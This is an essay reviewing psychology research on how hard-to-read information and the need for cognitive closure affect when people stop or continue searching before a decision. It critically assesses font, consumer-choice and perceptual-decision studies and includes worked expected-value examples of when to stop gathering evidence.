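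Attempts to reproduce other demonstrations have had mixed results. Another study by Song and Schwarz asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took aboard the ark. The ark was Noah's, but 88% answered "two". Only 53% made this mistake when the font was hard to read. Meyer and Frederick could not reproduce this result. They did reproduce an effect of fonts on football bets, but it was very small and disappeared when they phrased the question differently. Mohsenin's (2024) doctoral thesis at Bocconi University, *Less Explored Aspects of Disfluency*, describes another failed attempt, from 2021, in which Miroslav Sirota and colleagues used both the numerical reflection test and a verbal one that needs no arithmetic.

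The replications give little reason to think that a hard-to-read font makes people reason better. They also count against the opposite view, that it makes people eager to finish. Each problem in the reflection test has a wrong answer that comes to mind easily, so people eager to finish should have given that answer more often and scored lower, but the more than 7,000 people tested did neither. Valerie Thompson and colleagues, who ran three of the replications, also asked people how right their answers felt. A stronger need for closure should have made people surer, but the font made no difference. Three seconds of extra reading may be too little to make anyone want to stop.

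### Framing and profound nonsense

Two later lines of research offer some support for the idea that hard-to-read information prompts more thought. One concerns the framing effect, in which people prefer a safe option when outcomes are described as lives saved, but prefer a gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths. Careful thought should reduce the effect.

Korn, Ries and colleagues (2017), in *A hard-to-read font reduces the framing effect in a large sample*, found no reliable effect in a laboratory experiment with 158 students or an online one with 271 people. They then tested 732 people on a single scenario about a disease outbreak. In the clear font, 68% of people chose the safe option when the outcomes were described as lives saved and 36% when they were described as deaths, a gap of 32 percentage points. In the hard-to-read font, the figures were 62% and 42%, a gap of 20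 points. Korn and colleagues had registered the prediction of a smaller gap in advance, and the result was statistically significant in a one-sided test.

The earlier experiments weaken the case more than the paper's title suggests. Across the three experiments, the gap was smaller in the hard font in three of nine comparisons. Contrary to the prediction, it was larger in the other six, including all four scenarios in the online experiment. The researchers had warned the online participants that the font might be difficult, which could have led them to discount the feeling of difficulty, but a warning should cancel the effect rather than reverse it.

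The other line of research uses sentences that sound deep and mean nothing. In *Disfluency attenuates the reception of pseudoprofound and postmodernist bullshit* (Tracy, Porot and colleagues, 2023), 135 people rated how profound, believable, understandable and meaningful they found 60 such sentences, taken from a website that generates them automatically. The sentences appeared either in Calibri, a plain font, or in Vladimir Script, which imitates handwriting. The average of the four ratings was lower for sentences in the script font. The same effect appeared overall across four studies, one of which used whole paragraphs of imitation postmodernist prose.

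Tracy and colleagues suggest that the script font may have made people more analytical. However, their paper acknowledges that people also tend to believe and like things less when they are hard to read. This could lower the ratings without any closer reading, so a low rating may mean that someone examined a sentence and found it empty, or that they gave up on it early. One of the four ratings, understandability, is also close to a measure of legibility. The researchers found little evidence that the effect depended on a person's style of thinking.

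### Putting the choice off

In *Preference Fluency in Choice* (2007), Novemsky, Dhar and colleagues studied decisions with no correct answer. The products were the same for everyone, but the first study described them in either an easy or a difficult font. The other three asked people for either a few reasons for their choice or many, which is harder. People who experienced more difficulty were more likely to defer the choice in two of the four studies, and more likely to pick a compromise option, one that avoids the extremes, in the other two.

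These effects disappeared when the researchers led people to blame the difficulty on something unrelated to the choice. People seem to have deferred because they took the difficulty as a sign that they could not decide. If they had deferred because they could not follow the descriptions, the effects would have remained, since the font was just as hard to read. The noise experiments could not separate a feeling of difficulty from a loss of capacity as cleanly.

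Mohsenin replicated the deferral result with 602 people choosing between two blenders. The share who chose neither was 6.6% with an easy-to-read font and 15.3% with a hard-to-read cursive font.

The need for closure does not explain deferral well, because deferring lets a person escape the work (and can be a form of defensive termination) but leaves the question open. There are also simpler explanations. People tend to judge hard-to-read products less favourably, so some may have put off choosing between the blenders because neither appealed to them. Sela and Simonson (2025) argue in *The feeling of preference* that people choose readily when they feel they have a preference, or could form one, and are more likely to hedge or defer when they lack that feeling. A difficult font could weaken that feeling without strengthening anyone's wish for an answer.

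### Taking a shortcut

When people do choose, a hard-to-read font seems to change what they choose. *How perceptual disfluency affects consumer choices* (Mohsenin and Munz, 2025, *Journal of Consumer Research*) reports eleven preregistered experiments with 9,042 people. When product information was hard to read, people relied more on a familiar brand, a preferred country of origin or a recommendation, and less on details that take careful comparison, such as numerical specifications.

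Mohsenin's thesis reports the size of the effect in seven earlier registered studies. In each, one product had better specifications and the other had a more attractive brand or a recommendation. For example, one blender had more power, a larger capacity and more functions but came from an unknown brand, iTOChin, while its rival came from Hamilton Beach, a well-known brand in the United States. The table shows the percentage of people who chose the product with the better brand or the recommendation.

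| Product | What made the information hard to read | Easy to read | Hard to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blender, with the option to defer | Font | 23.5 | 33.0 |
| Coffee grinder | Font | 54.2 | 64.4 |
| Air fryer | Background image | 47.7 | 61.2 |
| Toaster | Font | 14.4 | 24.9 |
| Blender | Background image | 42.2 | 65.6 |
| Printer, quick decision | Background image | 48.0 | 77.0 |
| Printer, slow decision | Background image | 42.3 | 56.3 |
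| Blender | Low image resolution | 32.8 | 41.3 |

The shifts range from about 8 percentage points to 29, all in the same direction. The coffee grinder study entered its 1,807 participants in a lottery to win the outcome they chose, so they had a reason to choose well. This evidence is much stronger than any found for the alarm hypothesis.

Some participants may have skipped the text they found hard to read. Mohsenin and Munz (2025) checked this in *Disfluency Increases Reliance on Heuristic Cues in Consumer Choice*, a conference paper with six experiments, by looking only at people who could recall every feature of the blenders. Among them, 21.2% of those who read the easy font chose Hamilton Beach, compared with 30.5% of those who read the hard font, so skipping does not explain the whole effect. It may explain part of it, because in a sample of about 600 people, 250 readers of the easy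 font remembered every feature but only 210 readers of the hard font did.

The effect again shrank when participants could blame the font or the background for the difficulty. In the air fryer study, when the researchers drew attention to the source of the difficulty, about half of the participants chose the better brand whether the text was easy to read (49%) or hard (50.3%). In a similar experiment in the conference paper, 18% of people chose a recommended product when the font was easy to read, 34.5% when it was hard, and 24.5% when it was hard and they were warned about it. The warning removed more than half of the difference. The remaining difference was not statistically reliable, but the difficulty of reading could still have a small effect of its own.

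The conference paper also suggests why fonts matter in shops and not in maths tests. Mohsenin and Munz asked some people which toaster they would buy and others which had the better specifications. The hard-to-read font raised the share who picked the recommended toaster from 19.9% to 40.4% among would-be buyers, and from 9.9% to 15.9% among those judging specifications. The second increase could be due to chance. When people only need something good enough, they can settle the matter by following a recommendation, but they can't use it to work out which toaster has the higher wattage.

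This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The reflection test also gives people an easy way to avoid further thought, because the wrong answer to each problem comes to mind immediately. People who think of "ten cents" may not feel undecided, so the font would have no indecision to exaggerate.

Mohsenin and Munz conclude that hard-to-read information makes people think less deeply when making choices. Their direct evidence comes partly from self-reports. In one experiment, people who saw a distracting background described their thinking as somewhat more intuitive and less systematic than people who saw a plain one. Such reports are weak evidence of how much people thought, especially since someone who has just picked the famous brand may infer from that choice that they chose intuitively.

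The shortcut is not necessarily a mistake either. A well-known brand may indicate how reliable a blender is, which its wattage does not. Relying on the brand can be sensible for that purchase, but choosing health insurance by the insurer's name would ignore most of what matters.

### What difficulty means to the person who feels it

In *Fluency shapes evaluations*, Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) suggest why the same feeling can have different effects. They assume that ease is usually pleasant, but argue that people's expectations, beliefs and goals can change or even reverse its appeal.

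People judge how easy something is to read partly by comparing it with what they expected. An insurance buyer who expects forty pages of dense legal prose may find a dull policy easy to read, while someone who expects a leaflet would find the same policy tiring.

What people conclude from difficulty also depends on what they believe it indicates. In a 2001 experiment, Winkielman and Schwarz asked people to recall either four childhood events, which is easy, or twelve, which is hard. They told some participants that trouble remembering suggests a childhood in which nothing bad happened, and told others that it suggests the opposite. Among participants who heard the first explanation, those who had to recall twelve events rated their childhoods as happier than those who had to recall four, while among participants who heard the second, they rated them as less happy.

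The insurance buyer could likewise interpret small print in several ways. Someone who suspects the insurer is hiding something may read on more carefully. Someone who thinks "I'm no good at this" may pick the familiar name, and someone who thinks "this can't be settled tonight" may leave it until the weekend. An account this flexible can explain almost any result after the fact, so it is useful only when researchers measure or change people's interpretation before seeing what they do. The childhood experiment and the studies that warned people about a font both did this.

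Winkielman and colleagues connect disfluency with Kruglanski's work through people's goals, applying his distinction between nonspecific and specific needs to the feeling of ease. A traveller looking for a train platform welcomes a clear sign, while someone watching an ambiguous film may be disappointed if the plot turns out to be obvious. A person who wants a particular answer may dislike a clear message if it supports the other side. In support, the chapter cites experiments in which people in an exploratory frame of mind preferred unusual patterns to typical ones.

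In this account, an existing wish for certainty affects how people respond to difficulty. The argument that demanding information makes people settle on an answer early requires the reverse, that difficulty creates the wish for certainty. Both could be true, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The chapter is also mainly about what people like, and someone can dislike a text without ending their search any sooner.

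### From disfluency to a need for closure

The idea that hard-to-read text raises the need for closure is therefore an inference. The experiments on fonts and backgrounds recorded answers, choices and ratings. Winkielman and colleagues discuss disfluency and the need for closure together, but they report no test in which disfluency raised that need.

The move towards familiar brands and recommendations fits the need for closure best, because it resembles seizing. The larger effect in quick decisions about printers fits too, since hurry also raises the need. In one version of the abstract for the eleven experiments, perceived time pressure makes the effect stronger. But in another, Mohsenin and Munz say that the effect is stronger among people who believe that fast decisions are accurate. Such people may rely on a brand because they trust quick judgment, without particularly wanting to be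 finished.

The shortcut results could all occur without a need for closure. People may mistake a bad font for a hard choice and simplify the choice to make it manageable. The ratings of profound-sounding nonsense could also occur without it, since people may dislike text that is hard to read.

The first blender study is the most informative on this point because participants could choose the familiar brand or defer the decision. The hard-to-read font made both responses more common. If it had mainly made people want a definite answer, fewer of them should have deferred. Both responses save the work of comparing specifications. The study therefore supports the premise that disfluency makes continued thinking seem burdensome, but gives much less support to the premise that this burden makes people want closure.

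A better test could use the mock jury design. Researchers would print the complete and incomplete case summaries in clear and unclear fonts, and measure the need for closure directly. They would also tell some readers that any difficulty came from the font. If disfluency raises the need for closure, the unclear font should produce the same crossover as the printer noise, and the crossover should be smaller among readers who were told about the font.

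## When a need for closure shortens the search and when it lengthens it

If tedious policies do make the insurance buyer want an answer, the argument's third premise implies that the buyer will stop reading sooner. When people stop depends partly on their stopping threshold, the strength of evidence they require before they answer. A buyer with a low threshold signs as soon as one policy looks slightly cheaper, while a buyer with a high threshold reads on until the other policy has almost no chance of being better. A low threshold saves time but leads to more mistakes, because the first few clauses may happen to favour the worse policy.

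A short search doesn't prove that the threshold was low, because someone who finds a decisive clause on page three will stop early even if they require a lot of evidence. Experimenters therefore have to give everyone the same evidence, or use a model that separates the threshold from the other things that affect when people stop.

### Fewer looks and fewer pages

In the second experiment of *What makes you so sure?*, Mayseless and Kruglanski asked people to identify barely visible digits on a tachistoscope, a device that shows an image for a fraction of a second. Participants could look at each digit as many times as they liked. To raise the need for closure in one group, the researchers told them that intelligent people with good concentration form clear-cut opinions. They told a second group to be accurate and promised extra credits for getting nine digits out of ten right. A third group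 received neither message. Kruglanski reports that the closure group looked the fewest times and the accuracy group the most, with the third group in between.

This experiment avoids the main objection to the noise studies because nothing in it interfered with participants' ability to see or think. The most useful comparison is between the first group and the third, because the accuracy group had a reward for looking again. However, the first group may only have wanted to seem intelligent, which is different from finding an open question unpleasant.

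Webster, Richter and Kruglanski (1996) used a more lifelike task, which Kruglanski also describes. Psychology students played a personnel manager evaluating a job applicant. They saw a list of documents, including a résumé, references and transcripts, with the number of pages in each, and chose what to read before deciding. Students tested after a final examination asked for fewer pages than those tested before or after an ordinary class. Students asked for more pages when the researchers told them they would have to answer for their judgment.

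The students chose the documents before reading any, so the tired ones can't have asked for less because they had trouble following a difficult text. But they may have expected to have trouble, and asking for less may have reflected a sensible estimate of how much they could take in.

### Urgency in split-second decisions

Accumulator models give a mathematical account of when people stop gathering evidence in quick perceptual decisions, such as whether a patch of dots is drifting left or right. Each possible answer has a running total of evidence that grows as the person looks, and the first total to reach the threshold determines the answer. With a lower threshold, people respond faster and make more mistakes.

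In this work, "urgency" can mean either a threshold that is low from the start or a pressure to answer that builds up during a decision. *Of monkeys and men* describes two ways to model the second kind. In one, the threshold falls over time. In the other, the threshold stays fixed, but a signal that grows over time multiplies the evidence. Either way, someone who has stared at an ambiguous picture for three seconds will accept evidence that wouldn't have satisfied them after one. In these models, urgency describes how much evidence a person requires, whether or not they feel hurried. Kruglanski's urgency tendency, by contrast, is a motive, so researchers have to test whether the two occur together.

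Evans, Rae and colleagues tested this with the questionnaire and a low threshold in *Need for closure is associated with urgency in perceptual decision-making* (2017). In their first experiment, 47 people each made 416 decisions about whether a flickering square of black and white pixels was mostly light or mostly dark. Each pixel in a light square had only a 53% chance of being white. The instructions were to go quickly in half of the blocks and to avoid errors in the other half.

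Some people respond quickly because they see well or press keys fast, so the researchers fitted a model that estimates these abilities separately from the threshold. They measured caution as *b* − *A*/2, where *b* is the threshold and *A* is the largest head start an answer can have before any evidence arrives. Head starts vary evenly between zero and *A*, so *b* − *A*/2 is the average amount of evidence a person needs to collect. When people were hurrying, those with a higher need for closure tended to be less cautious (*r* = −.32), and the questionnaire accounted for about a tenth of the variation in caution. None of the model's other quantities correlated reliably with the need for closure. When people were trying to avoid errors, the correlation between caution and the need for closure was only −.05.

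The second experiment gave weaker support. Among 107 students who judged the direction of moving dots, all under instructions to be quick but reasonably accurate, the correlation with caution was −.12, which was not distinguishable from zero. Evans and colleagues then fitted a stricter model in which a person's threshold depended only on their questionnaire score:

threshold = *y* + *k* / score

Here *y* is a shared baseline, and *k* determines how much the score affects the threshold. If *k* is zero, everyone has the same threshold, while a positive *k* gives high scorers a lower one. The data were about six times as likely if *k* was positive as if it was zero, though this ratio fell to about two under other reasonable starting assumptions.

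The researchers also point out that the 99% interval for *k* lay above zero. This means little, because their model did not allow *k* to be negative and so could never have shown that high scorers were more cautious. The interval stayed above zero even when the researchers shuffled the scores at random among the participants. The model also fitted the data only slightly better than one that gave everyone the same threshold. The two experiments suggest a small link between the need for closure and a low threshold, mainly among people already under pressure to be quick.

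Viola, Tosoni and colleagues (2015), in *Need for Cognitive Closure Modulates How Perceptual Decisions Are Affected*, used moving dots to study what makes people look for longer. They gave 373 people a version of the questionnaire, invited some with low, medium and high scores to the laboratory, and analysed results from 55. They adjusted the display to each person's eyesight so that in the easy version the person could pick out a given direction about 75% of the time, and in the hard version they were as likely to answer left as right. The person could win or lose 30 points when the dots were red, and nothing was at stake when they were green.

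Low scorers took longest overall. They and the medium scorers slowed down when the dots were hard to read, but high scorers did not reliably do so. The points slowed the medium and high scorers but not the low ones. Viola and colleagues take the extra time as a sign of effort. They suggest that people low in the need for closure work at a problem because it interests them, while people high in it do so when there is something to gain.

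But the researchers had set the hard dots at the level where a person could no longer tell left from right, so looking longer would have helped little. High scorers may have lost nothing by answering quickly. People who took longer were also no more accurate than others in any condition. The statistical evidence is modest too, because most groups had fewer than twenty people and the differences between groups only just reached significance. The paper also reports an effect size for the points that is above the measure's maximum possible value. Still, if the result holds, people who want closure looked longer when a right answer was worth something, so they don't simply have a fixed low threshold.

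### When people who want closure keep looking

Other studies have found that a high need for closure can lead people to search more than others do. Strojny, Kossowska and Strojny (2016) review several of them in *When the Need for Closure Promotes Complex Cognition*, including one by Kruglanski, Peri and Zakai (1991) in which people had to work out who had made a drawing. People high in the need for closure looked for less information than people low in it when the choice was easy and they were fairly confident of their first guess, but looked for more when the choice was hard and their confidence was low.

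Studies of shoppers suggest something similar. In the simulated shop that Vermeir and colleagues used to study crystallization, people with a high need for closure looked up more information than people with a low need when the brands were unfamiliar. Houghton and Grewal (2000) found that a high need went with a shorter search only when people already knew the product and had an opinion about it. Otherwise the need made no difference.

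Jaśko, Czernatowicz-Kukuczka and colleagues (2015) examined the question in *Individual differences in response to uncertainty and decision making*, using an abstract task about which nobody could have a prior opinion. Participants saw a grid of 25 grey boxes, each hiding one of two colours, and had to say which colour was more common. They could open as many boxes as they liked before answering, and could be certain of the answer once they had found thirteen boxes of one colour.

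Each participant played two rounds of ten grids. In one round, a correct answer won 100 points and a wrong one lost 100, however many boxes the person had opened. In the other, the prize started at 250 points and fell by ten with every box opened, while a wrong answer still lost 100.

In the first study, 115 students opened an average of 16.7 boxes per grid when boxes were free and 9.6 when they cost points. In the free round, the need for closure correlated at .16 with the number of boxes opened, which could be due to chance. The correlation rose to .20 and became statistically reliable after the researchers removed one unusually influential participant. Students with a higher need for closure also took slightly longer to decide in both rounds.

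Anxiety about being wrong does not seem to explain why high scorers opened more boxes. The researchers measured this anxiety with statements such as "I worry about making mistakes", and it correlated at .49 with the need for closure. But anxious students did not open more boxes in general. Among students with the same level of anxiety, each additional point on the six-point need for closure scale went with 2.7 more boxes.

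The second study, with 223 people, varied whether participants had a rule to follow. Before the free round, the researchers told some participants that people open 24 boxes on average and are right 90% of the time. They told others that people open 8 boxes on average, with the same accuracy, and told the rest nothing. For the costly round, the averages were 15 and 5 boxes. The table shows how the need for closure correlated with the number of boxes opened.

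| What participants heard | Average boxes opened, free round | Correlation with the need, free round | Correlation with the need, costly round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3 | .27 | .08 |
| Other people open many boxes | 14.8 | .19 | .15 |
| Other people open few boxes | 10.8 | −.22 | .00 |

Only the .27 is reliably different from zero. However, the relationship between the need for closure and the number of boxes opened differed reliably between people who were told nothing and people who were told that few boxes were enough. With no rule to follow, high scorers opened more boxes than low scorers. Being told that eight boxes were enough removed that tendency and may even have reversed it, but the study can't establish a reversal.

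These correlations are small, but they count against the idea that people who want closure always take the first answer they find. In the free round, high scorers also used the better strategy, since each box took only a little time and made a correct answer more likely.

### Why wanting an answer can mean more work

Strojny and colleagues explain the longer searches as a conflict between urgency and permanence. Someone who wants closure wants an answer soon, but also wants one that will last. In Kruglanski and Webster's theory, the wish for permanence includes both wanting to protect what one already knows and wanting to make sure that what one learns next is secure. A hasty answer to a hard question satisfies the wish for speed, but new information may soon overturn it. A person who expects that has reason to tolerate uncertainty for longer.

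This explanation is plausible but requires a change to the usual account, in which permanence matters only once a belief has crystallized. People who are still opening boxes have no belief to protect, so the wish for a lasting answer would have to influence them before one forms. Strojny and colleagues also concede that no study had measured the two tendencies separately, so a researcher could attribute any short search to urgency and any long one to permanence.

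Jaśko and colleagues suggest that the box task may be the first clear case of the conflict, because people with a higher need for closure opened more boxes when opening them was free but not when it lost them points. The results are less clear than that. In the first study, the correlation was .16 in the free round and .14 in the penalty round before the researchers removed the influential participant. The second study shows a larger difference between the rounds, at least among people who had no rule to follow, but Jaśko and colleagues note that people opened fewer boxes in the penalty round and varied less, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

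Yoram Bar-Tal and Małgorzata Kossowska offer a different explanation. They argue that wanting a clear answer leads to quick, simple decisions only in people who believe they can reach one. In a 2013 study, they found that among people who doubted this ability, a higher need for closure went with slower and more complex decisions. An earlier experiment of theirs found a similar pattern in memory. Participants heard that someone made a friendly or unfriendly first impression, read more about the person, and later had an unexpected memory test. A higher need for closure went with better memory for whatever fitted the first impression among people who felt able to reach closure, but with worse memory for it among the others.

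An insurance buyer who thinks "I can usually tell a good policy" may therefore stop at the first plausible one, while a buyer who wants an answer just as much but thinks "I always get these wrong" may keep reading. This explanation fits the results well, but it is less helpful when researchers measure people's actual capacity instead of their beliefs about their ability. Strojny found that when their need for closure was high, people with a large working memory were *less* inclined to favour evidence for their existing view. Feeling able and being able thus seem to have opposite effects. Both findings may be right, since a person with a good memory can check a lot of evidence quickly, but a researcher who uses "ability" to mean both could explain either result.

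Sankaran, Szumowska and Kossowska (2017), in *When the going gets tough, the tough get going*, offer a simpler account, in which people who want closure do whatever is needed to get it. When participants could reach an answer by either an easy or a demanding route, those with a higher need for closure put in less effort, unless the task seemed important. When only the demanding route was available, those with a higher need put in more effort, whether or not the task was important. In a third study, people high in the need chose the strategy that served closure better even when it took more work. The box task fits this account, because people who hear that eight boxes are usually enough have an easy route to closure, while people who don't hear this can only be sure by opening more.

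People may also work harder now to avoid work later. *Working Hard to Take the Easy Way Out* (Otto, Clarkson and Martin, 2022) reports three experiments that tested this. Their summary for estate agents, *Making Tough Choices Today for an Easier Tomorrow*, describes one in which participants could choose a dish from a menu themselves or let the researchers select one at random. Some expected to make one decision like this and others expected several. People who wanted closure were more likely to choose for themselves when they expected more decisions, and they remembered more of the menu afterwards.

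In the second experiment, people who wanted closure put in more effort when they had no easily justified option, such as an expert's recommendation or an earlier choice of their own. In the third, early effort reduced the effort people put into similar decisions later. An insurance buyer who has to renew every year might likewise read the policies thoroughly once and then keep the same one for a decade. Observing only the first purchase or only the renewals would give a misleading picture of how carefully the buyer decides.

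### Looking for evidence against a first impression

The need for closure might affect which information people choose, as well as how much. Earlier work suggests that people who want closure look for information that fits their hypothesis. In a 1988 experiment that Kruglanski describes, people had to test whether someone was an architect. Those with a high need for closure preferred to ask about features typical of architects, such as creativity, which painters share. Those who wanted to avoid closure preferred questions that would distinguish an architect from a painter, such as whether the person was good at mathematics.

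*Search for Expectancy-Inconsistent Information Reduces Uncertainty Better* makes the opposite prediction for people with spare mental capacity. An unanswered question that threatens a first impression creates uncertainty, so someone who wants closure may prefer to resolve it. But fitting a conflicting answer into an existing view takes effort, so people whose mental capacity is already in use are likely to avoid such questions.

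In the first of the paper's two studies, 65 high school students imagined meeting someone who seemed dishonest at first glance. They rated how useful various questions would be for finding out whether he really was. Some questions fitted the impression, such as whether he had cheated in an exam, and others went against it, such as whether he had returned money he found in the street. In the second study, 74 students imagined they had inherited a fashion shop and had to decide whether to keep its manager. They read the opening lines of ten opinions about him and chose up to five to read in full. In both studies, some students had to remember a string of eight characters during the task.

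According to the paper, a higher need for closure went with a stronger preference for challenging information among students with nothing to remember, and with a weaker preference among those holding the string in memory. The evidence for this is poor. Students with the string did not find the task reliably harder, and in the second study they rated it slightly easier, so the string probably did not reduce their capacity much. In the first study, neither relationship was reliable on its own. The regression slopes printed for both studies also have the opposite signs to the relationships described in the text. If the slopes are right, a higher need for closure went with a stronger preference for challenging information among students with the string, not those without it.

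### Can the theory be refuted?

If a need for closure can make people search less or more, and can lead them towards agreeable evidence or away from it, readers may fairly ask what the theory rules out. Kruglanski's book predicts both shorter and longer searches. In one chapter he writes that people with a high need for closure who lack an opinion may be eager to gather information. In the next chapter he states without qualification that the higher the need, the less information people will process.

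Researchers can test the theory only if they specify beforehand which prediction applies, rather than deciding after the search that people who stopped early must have had a crystallized belief. Kruglanski, Peri and Zakai avoided this problem by comparing easy choices, where people began with a confident guess, to hard ones, where they did not.

Whether someone starts with an opinion can't be the only condition, though. The mock jurors who had no legal analysis to rely on gave in more readily in a noisy room, and Kruglanski adds that they spent less time arguing. People choosing between unfamiliar brands had no opinion either, yet a high need for closure made them search longer. Unlike the shoppers, the jurors had a partner whose verdict they could adopt.

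The results therefore suggest a more specific version of the theory. A stronger need for closure should shorten the search when a credible answer is already available, whether from an earlier opinion, a recommendation or a simple rule, and when looking further takes a lot of effort, time or money. It should lengthen the search when no available answer seems safe and more information is easy to get and likely to settle the decision. Expecting to face the same decision again should also lengthen it.

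In this version, the third premise is most likely to hold for taxing information, which by definition takes effort to process. The insurance buyer with forty dense pages to read and a recommendation from a colleague will probably stop early. If the buyer distrusts the colleague and finds a free website that compares the two policies clause by clause, the same wish for an answer could lengthen the search.

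The digit experiments are harder to fit in. In the 1987 study, people began without an opinion and could look as often as they liked, yet those with a raised need for closure looked the fewest times. Roets's high scorers were similarly reluctant to keep looking at harder digits. Perhaps a first glimpse suggested a digit that seemed good enough. Or perhaps the difference is that opening enough boxes guarantees the answer, which repeated glimpses of a blurred digit do not. Both explanations come after the fact, but researchers could test the second by locking thirteen of the 25 boxes, so that participants could never find thirteen of one colour. If people who want closure search longer only when they can reach certainty, high scorers should open more boxes than low scorers when every box can be opened, but not when thirteen are locked.

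A similar task also offers a way to measure urgency and permanence separately. *Increased decision thresholds trigger extended information gathering across the compulsivity spectrum* used a model of how people turn over cards of two colours before deciding which colour is more common. The model fitted best when each further card felt more burdensome than the last, so that people accepted weaker and weaker evidence as they went on. When cards were free, the threshold for how much evidence people required began to fall later in those who were highly compulsive. A similar model could show whether people with a high need for closure start with a higher threshold, as a wish for a lasting answer implies, or whether their threshold falls sooner, as urgency implies. Researchers would have to check that the model suited the task, since *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control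 during value-based choice* warns that an unsuitable model can make people seem to adjust their decision-making when they haven't.

Some results would count against even the more specific version of the theory. Suppose researchers recorded participants' confidence before the search, made sure the participants did not care which answer was right, and then raised their need for closure. One such result would be that participants who were already confident searched longer than a comparison group, even though searching was costly and they would never face the question again. Another would be that participants with no credible answer stopped sooner and guessed, even though free information was certain to settle the question.

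## Telling defensive termination from productive uncertainty

Judging whether a person was right to end or continue a search requires asking why they did so and whether the evidence and the stakes warranted it. The length of the search is not enough to go on, because an insurance buyer who is still comparing policies after three months may be thorough or may dread signing.

Stopping to escape tiresome work is defensive termination only if the evidence and the stakes did not justify stopping. Uncertainty is productive only if the person is doing something that could improve the answer. Both terms are judgments about what a person did, whereas the urgency and permanence that Kruglanski and Webster describe are tendencies, so a buyer with a strong sense of urgency can still stop at the right moment.

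### Four outcomes

A person can stop deliberating or continue, and either choice can be right or wrong in the circumstances. Some cases of each of these four outcomes are easy to misread.

A justified decision to stop can look like escape. Suppose a buyer has worked out that two policies cannot differ by more than $40 a year and then, sick of reading, signs one with relief. The buyer may well have stopped to escape, but was right to stop, because saving at most $40 a year isn't worth another evening of reading.

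Defensive termination can follow a long and careful search. Suppose a health insurance buyer who takes an expensive medicine has spent three evenings entering premiums into a spreadsheet. She still needs to know whether the cheaper policy covers the medicine, but finding out would take forty minutes on hold with the insurer. She signs without calling. She looks thorough, but she stopped to avoid a tiresome call that could have saved her thousands of dollars.

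Productive uncertainty can look like doing nothing. A doctor whose patient has a mild stomach ache, possibly early appendicitis, may send her home and ask her to come back in the morning, or sooner if the pain gets worse. Appendicitis usually becomes easier to recognise as it develops, so waiting is a way to gather evidence if the delay is safe and someone examines her again.

The fourth outcome, unproductive openness, means keeping a question open without doing anything likely to improve the answer. It includes rumination, chronic indecision and the avoidance of commitment, and it can pass for rigour. *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, who insisted that nobody had shown that smoking causes lung cancer. Fisher suggested that a gene might predispose some people both to smoke and to develop the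 disease. This was a real alternative explanation of the kind statisticians are supposed to raise, but Fisher smoked and consulted for tobacco firms, so he had reasons to want the question left open. Yudkowsky replies to such demands for more evidence that evidence is often expensive and slow to gather, and that people can act on what they have and change their minds later. For example, smokers could have quit while geneticists looked for the gene.

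Fisher may have wanted to avoid one particular conclusion, whereas a chronically indecisive person avoids conclusions in general. Stopping too soon is also not always defensive. A buyer who misreads a clause and honestly thinks it settles the matter is not trying to escape anything.

### What another clue is worth

The usual standard for judging whether a stop is justified is that people should stop when the benefit of more information no longer justifies what it takes to get it. *Active information sampling in health and disease* (Attaallah, Petitet and Husain, 2025) sets out this standard in a review of research on information gathering.

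Suppose one of two policies is better, and the buyer has no reason to favour either before reading the documents. Each clue in the documents points to the better policy 70% of the time, independently of the others. Choosing correctly is worth 100 and choosing wrongly is worth nothing. A clue for one policy cancels a clue for the other, so only the lead matters, which is the number of clues by which one policy is ahead. With a lead of *k*, the odds that the leading policy is better are (0.7 / 0.3)^*k*. A lead of one gives odds of 7 to 3, or 70%, a lead of two gives 49 to 9, or 84%, and a lead of three gives 343 to 27, or 93%.

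A higher lead takes more clues to reach. Each clue moves the lead towards the better policy by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. A buyer who stops at a lead of two will favour the better policy about 84.5% of the time and the worse one otherwise, so the final lead averages 1.38 towards the better policy. Reaching a lead of two therefore takes an average of 1.38 / 0.4, or about 3.4 clues.

| Lead at which the buyer stops | Chance of being right | Average number of clues | Worth going this far if each clue costs less than |
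|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 84% | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 93% | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 97% | 9.3 | 1.4 |

The last column compares each lead with the one before it. Going from a lead of one to a lead of two raises the expected value of the choice by 14.5 and takes 2.45 more clues, so it is worthwhile only if a clue costs less than about 5.9. If each clue costs 8, the buyer should stop after the first one, because that returns 62 on average and waiting for a lead of two returns only 57. This buyer will pick the worse policy 30% of the time, even though stopping after one clue was the right decision.

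It is less clear which burdens of searching should count as reasons to stop. Attaallah and colleagues include boredom, fatigue and the strain of paying attention, which can make it reasonable to stop early even when information is free. But if boredom always counts in full, anyone who stops out of boredom is right to stop, and defensive termination becomes impossible. If it doesn't count at all, even buying the first decent toaster to get out of the shop is defensive termination.

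One solution is to value tedium at the amount of money the person would accept for enduring it when rested. A buyer who would gladly have done another evening's reading for $50, but gives up an expected saving of $500 to avoid it, has stopped too early. Their valuation in the moment can differ from their rested one because, as Attaallah and colleagues note, people do not always perceive the burden of a task accurately. For example, readers of a difficult font expect a task to take much longer than readers of an easy font do.

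In the research that Attaallah and colleagues review, people often stopped too early when information was cheap or free, but gathered too much when each piece had a price. Perhaps they don't adjust their habits enough when the price changes.

The example also assumes that the buyer knows how reliable the clues are, which real buyers rarely do. Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2022), in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, model a person who dislikes not knowing the odds, and find that this aversion can cause both learning for too long and stopping too soon.

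### Stopping too soon and being too sure

When clues are expensive, a buyer can reasonably stop after one, but one clue supports only 70% confidence, whatever its price. The buyer could reasonably claim 95% only once one answer led by four clues, which takes more than nine clues on average.

People can make either error without the other. Suppose each clue costs only 1. A buyer who stops after the first clue and says "I'm about 70% sure" is perfectly calibrated, but has given up about 18 points by not continuing to a lead of four. A buyer who waits for a lead of three and then claims to be certain has searched much better but is overconfident, because such buyers are wrong about one time in fourteen.

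Overconfidence can also make someone stop too soon. A buyer who knows that the evidence supports only 70% confidence can see that two contrary clues in a row would reverse the choice, so it makes sense to keep reading. A buyer who mistakenly feels 95% sure would need four contrary clues in a row, so this buyer expects further reading to be a waste of time and stops early without feeling at fault.

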